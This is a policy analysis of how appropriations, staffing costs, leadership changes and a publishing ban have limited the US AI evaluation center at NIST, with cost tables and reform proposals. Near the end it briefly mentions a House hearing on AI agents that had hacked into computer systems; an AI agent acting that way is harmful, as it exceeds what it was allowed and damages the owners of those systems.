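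The administration proposed larger cuts to NSF than to NIST. For fiscal 2026 it asked Congress to cut the foundation's budget by 57 percent. Senate Appropriations Committee Democrats compared the resulting budget to the foundation's budget in 2000. Congress provided $8.75 billion, about 3 percent less than in 2025. NSF's main research account stayed at $7.18 billion.

The final bill also included $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, according to Federal Budget IQ. Biden had requested the same amount for fiscal 2025, without success. Appropriators told NSF to distribute research funds equitably among its basic research divisions and its technology directorate, which limits how far the agency can protect AI funding by cutting other sciences.

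The two chambers are much further apart on NSF for fiscal 2027 than on the center. The administration requested about $4 billion. The House bill provides $7 billion, 20 percent less than in 2026, and the Senate draft provides $8.8 billion, slightly more than in 2026.

### The December 11 deadline

A continuing resolution has funded CJS agencies since October 1 and expires on December 11, 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for federal research funding, wrote in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that negotiators in the final weeks of the outgoing Congress had still not settled the amounts or the limits on the administration's power to delay and redirect money. The foundation wants stronger limits because an agency benefits little from a larger appropriation if it cannot spend the money.

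Congress could finish a regular bill, extend the stopgap into January, or extend it for the whole year, as it did in 2025. Democrats take over both chambers in January. A year-long extension at 2026 levels would leave the center without the House's $15 million ceiling, but it would spare NIST's own research the House's $119 million cut.

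## How far money explains the center's small staff

A ceiling of $10 million a year would keep any testing office small. The center's exact size is unclear. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, describes six small teams but gives no headcount. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Britain's AI Security Institute, the closest foreign equivalent, has more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding.

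Other comparisons with Britain give different ratios. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The AP counted only the $10 million from Congress, while Transformer added $5 million a year from the Technology Modernization Fund. Both ratios imply that the British institute has a budget of $80 million to $90 million and spends up to twice as much per employee as the center. At that rate, the center could employ fewer people on its current budget than it does now.

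### Complaints of shortage, 2023 and 2024

NIST was short of money before the center existed, most visibly for its buildings. In February 2023 a National Academies panel endorsed a plan to more than triple the agency's construction and maintenance budget (Thomas, *Study sounds alarm on decaying NIST facilities* (2023)). The plan called for an extra $300 million to $400 million a year for a decade, according to Physics World, and the panel wanted at least another $120 million a year to prevent further decay. Locascio, then NIST's director, told a scientific conference that March that her staff worked in buildings that were "decaying and flooding every day" (Research Professional News, *National Institute of Standards and Technology director raises concerns* (2023)). A year later Congress cut the money for NIST's own buildings by about a third.

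The center now has its offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, away from NIST's main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, so the leaks there are weak evidence of its working conditions. The repairs matter to the center mostly because they compete with it for money from the same appropriators.

Outsiders soon made the same complaint about the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told VentureBeat that it was an "unfunded mandate". She had no inside knowledge of the budget, but she was right until Congress funded the institute that March.

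Locascio, then NIST's director, told the House Science Committee in May 2024 that the fiscal 2024 cut had forced the agency to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdocs, and scale back some programs, Taylor reported. This is the most direct testimony that a decision by appropriators kept NIST from hiring. But it concerned the whole agency, and the act that made the cut also set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute.

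### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 the threat to staffing came from the new administration. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdocs and more than half the staff of its semiconductor program. The article described the institute as "gutted". The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left earlier that month, and the administration had left the institute's staff out of the delegation to an AI summit in Paris.

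According to Fortune (2025), the administration was targeting employees still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. The institute was especially vulnerable because it was 15 months old and had received its first budget 11 months earlier, so many of its staff must have been recent hires.

The figure of 497 came from unnamed sources describing a plan and is not a count of people who lost their jobs. The institute survived, and Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026. Congress kept NIST's own research budget level that year, so a lack of money did not force the plan on the agency.

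### Three leaders in 2026

By December 2025 the center was recruiting again. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to work there as federal employees, as guest researchers or through nonprofit groups.

Then the center lost two directors in about three months. The first, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reported that the White House removed him in April 2026, four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. But the Commerce Department said Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose someone else, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

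His replacement was Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, who resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a Commerce official as saying that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the department expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not done so when the AP published its story in November.

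In June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By September 30 the careers page listed each of the six teams as "not hiring at this time". In November the AP reported that staff had left the center and that the administration had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP attributed the reporting arrangement to two former officials who knew of the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff.

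### How many people $10 million can support

In its published cost model for the center, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. IFP multiplied the top regular federal salary in Washington in 2025, $195,200, by 1.8, NIST's usual ratio for covering benefits and other running costs.

At $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for 28 people if none of it goes to computing. IFP sets computing at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead. That is about $740,000 of a $10 million budget, and the rest pays for 26 people. Adding the model's 10 percent for other overhead and 10 percent for contracts and grants raises the cost per person to about $454,000 and lowers the number to 22.

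The table applies the two costs to other budgets, rounding down.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | People at $350,000 each | People at $454,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ceiling for fiscal 2026 | 28 | 22 |
| $15 million | House ceiling for fiscal 2027 | 42 | 33 |
| $20 million | House authorization bill | 57 | 44 |
| $28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 80 | 61 |
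| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped center | 240 | 184 |

These figures assume that NIST gives the center the maximum and that everyone costs the same. IFP acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates that of senior researchers. The multiplier may also be too high for people who test software, because it comes from an agency with many laboratories. But computing could leave less money for staff. If the center spent $3 million of its $10 million on computing, the rest would pay for 20 people at $350,000 each.

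On any of these assumptions, $10 million pays for 20 to 30 people. Even a well-run center with a permanent director and full freedom to hire would have been far smaller than Britain's, unless it found money elsewhere.

### What Congress limited

Appropriators have twice declined to fund the larger center a president requested. Biden's request for fiscal 2025 lapsed when Congress passed a stopgap spending bill. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides that NIST showed its advisers in June 2026. (IFP gives the request as $27 million.) The House committee allotted $15 million, including grants.

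The 2027 case is the strongest evidence against the appropriators. The administration proposed cutting NIST's own research and increasing the center's funding. House appropriators accepted the cut but allowed less than a third of the increase. The $13 million difference between the request and the House ceiling would pay for about 28 people at the higher cost per person in the table.

Late bills have made hiring harder too, because a manager who doesn't know next year's budget will hesitate to offer someone a permanent job.

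Congress also controls federal pay. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that the center needed more resources and that the experts it wanted could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wanted to recruit them for short "tours of duty". According to IFP, special hiring rules let NIST pay senior scientists more than the normal limit. The center also requires its employees to be US citizens and to work in person, which shrinks the pool of candidates at any salary.

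Appropriators may even have limited the amount in the authorization bill, which separately caps expert hires. Transformer's sources said House members could not formally offer larger sums because a procedural rule held the bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Roll Call, however, reported that Obernolte did offer his amendment.

### What the administration controlled

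The executive branch made the decisions behind the planned dismissals, the removal of Burns, the empty director's post, the ban on publishing and the White House reporting line. None of these decisions saved the center a meaningful amount of money. They could easily have left it with fewer staff, because researchers who can earn more elsewhere often take government jobs for the influence and the chance to publish, and by mid-2026 the center offered less of both. Transformer found that the center had been only "peripherally involved" when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it seems to have tested them.

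The cause of the hiring halt is harder to determine. The center was recruiting in December 2025 and had stopped by September 2026, under the same $10 million ceiling. It might have filled its posts in between, but the AP reported departures. The administration might have ordered a halt while it decided what to do with the center. The budget is also a plausible cause. The Technology Modernization Fund money covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the center faced a drop from about $15 million to $10 million on October 1, the day after NIST updated the page. At the higher cost per person in the table, that drop would reduce the number of staff the center could afford from 33 to 22.

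NIST could have made that drop smaller. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of the STRS account is flexible, and doubling the center's $10 million would have taken 1.2 percent of the account's 2026 money for NIST's own research. But the administration would have had to ask appropriators first, and the move would have further reduced funding for laboratories that had just absorbed a cut.

### Unspent money and outside help

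It is uncertain whether the center spent everything Congress allowed it. FedScoop reported that the center "received" $10 million in each of three fiscal years, but that amount was a ceiling, and the center may have received less. NIST's June 2026 slides give $11 million as the center's starting level for the 2027 request. That suggests NIST planned to use roughly the full amount in 2026, but a planning figure doesn't show what the center spent, and this one doesn't cover 2024 or 2025.

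The center can stretch its budget in several ways. AI companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and guest researchers can work there without filling a regular post. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the company's partnership with the center. Other agencies can lend the center staff or pay it for evaluations.

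IFP called borrowed staff and work for other agencies "piecemeal" and judged them insufficient even for a limited version of the center. An office that depends on developers for access and tools is also in a weak position to criticize them. Still, a headcount based only on the appropriation probably understates how much work the center can do.

### How large the center should be

Proposals for a bigger center vary widely. IFP estimates that running basic evaluations and writing basic standards would cost $26 million a year, and that carrying out everything in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, the largest item, and $13.7 million for running the evaluations and tracking AI progress. Obernolte told Kratsios that the right amount was close to $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren of California,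 the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported his amendment.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers for more money and support for the center, the AP reported. Anthropic called for $15 million for NIST's AI work in April 2023, before the center existed, and by late 2024 groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were lobbying Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). The companies' support doesn't prove that the center would be a strict examiner, because a voluntary testing office with good engineers is useful to them and they may prefer it to a regulator.

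IFP's estimate deserves some caution. Its staff based it on conversations with people at AI evaluation organizations and comparisons with staffing at places such as the British institute, so it was likely to resemble Britain's budget. IFP also notes that much of the engineering work comes early, because a finished test can run for years before it needs major changes. This supports a temporary increase in staff as much as a permanent one, although models have recently been quick to become too capable for existing tests.

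One argument for keeping the center small is Lucas's worry that new duties would distract NIST from its core programs. The agency's laboratories have lost funding since he raised it. Members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already criticized NIST in December 2023 for planning AI safety grants without announcing a competition. They also complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential". Someone who shares those doubts could reasonably want to see results before increasing the budget eightfold.

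OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American center found, according to Transformer. This difference could be a reason to withhold money from the center or a result of underfunding. The ban on publishing makes it harder to tell which, because the center can't show Congress its best work.

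More money would not give the center authority over AI companies or other federal agencies, which do not have to act on its findings. The British institute has no regulatory powers, but it has closer ties to the rest of its government. Transformer argued that even with a budget as large as the British institute's, the American center might not have the same influence.

Some reformers would put much of the testing elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, assign them to AI companies and pay for the system with fees from companies that opt in. Developers could no longer pick their own examiners, and the work would depend less on annual appropriations. The same organization's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests that the Commerce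 Department sponsor a federally funded research center with more flexibility than NIST. Both plans would still need government experts to judge the outside work.

Others doubt that new oversight is needed. At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, about AI agents that had hacked into computer systems, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, urged more aggressive use of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, according to CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the same hearing that Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models before release and give independent evaluators access. Both approaches would still require technical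 staff in government, because the Federal Trade Commission would need experts to show that a company had been careless, and someone would need to check the mandatory tests.
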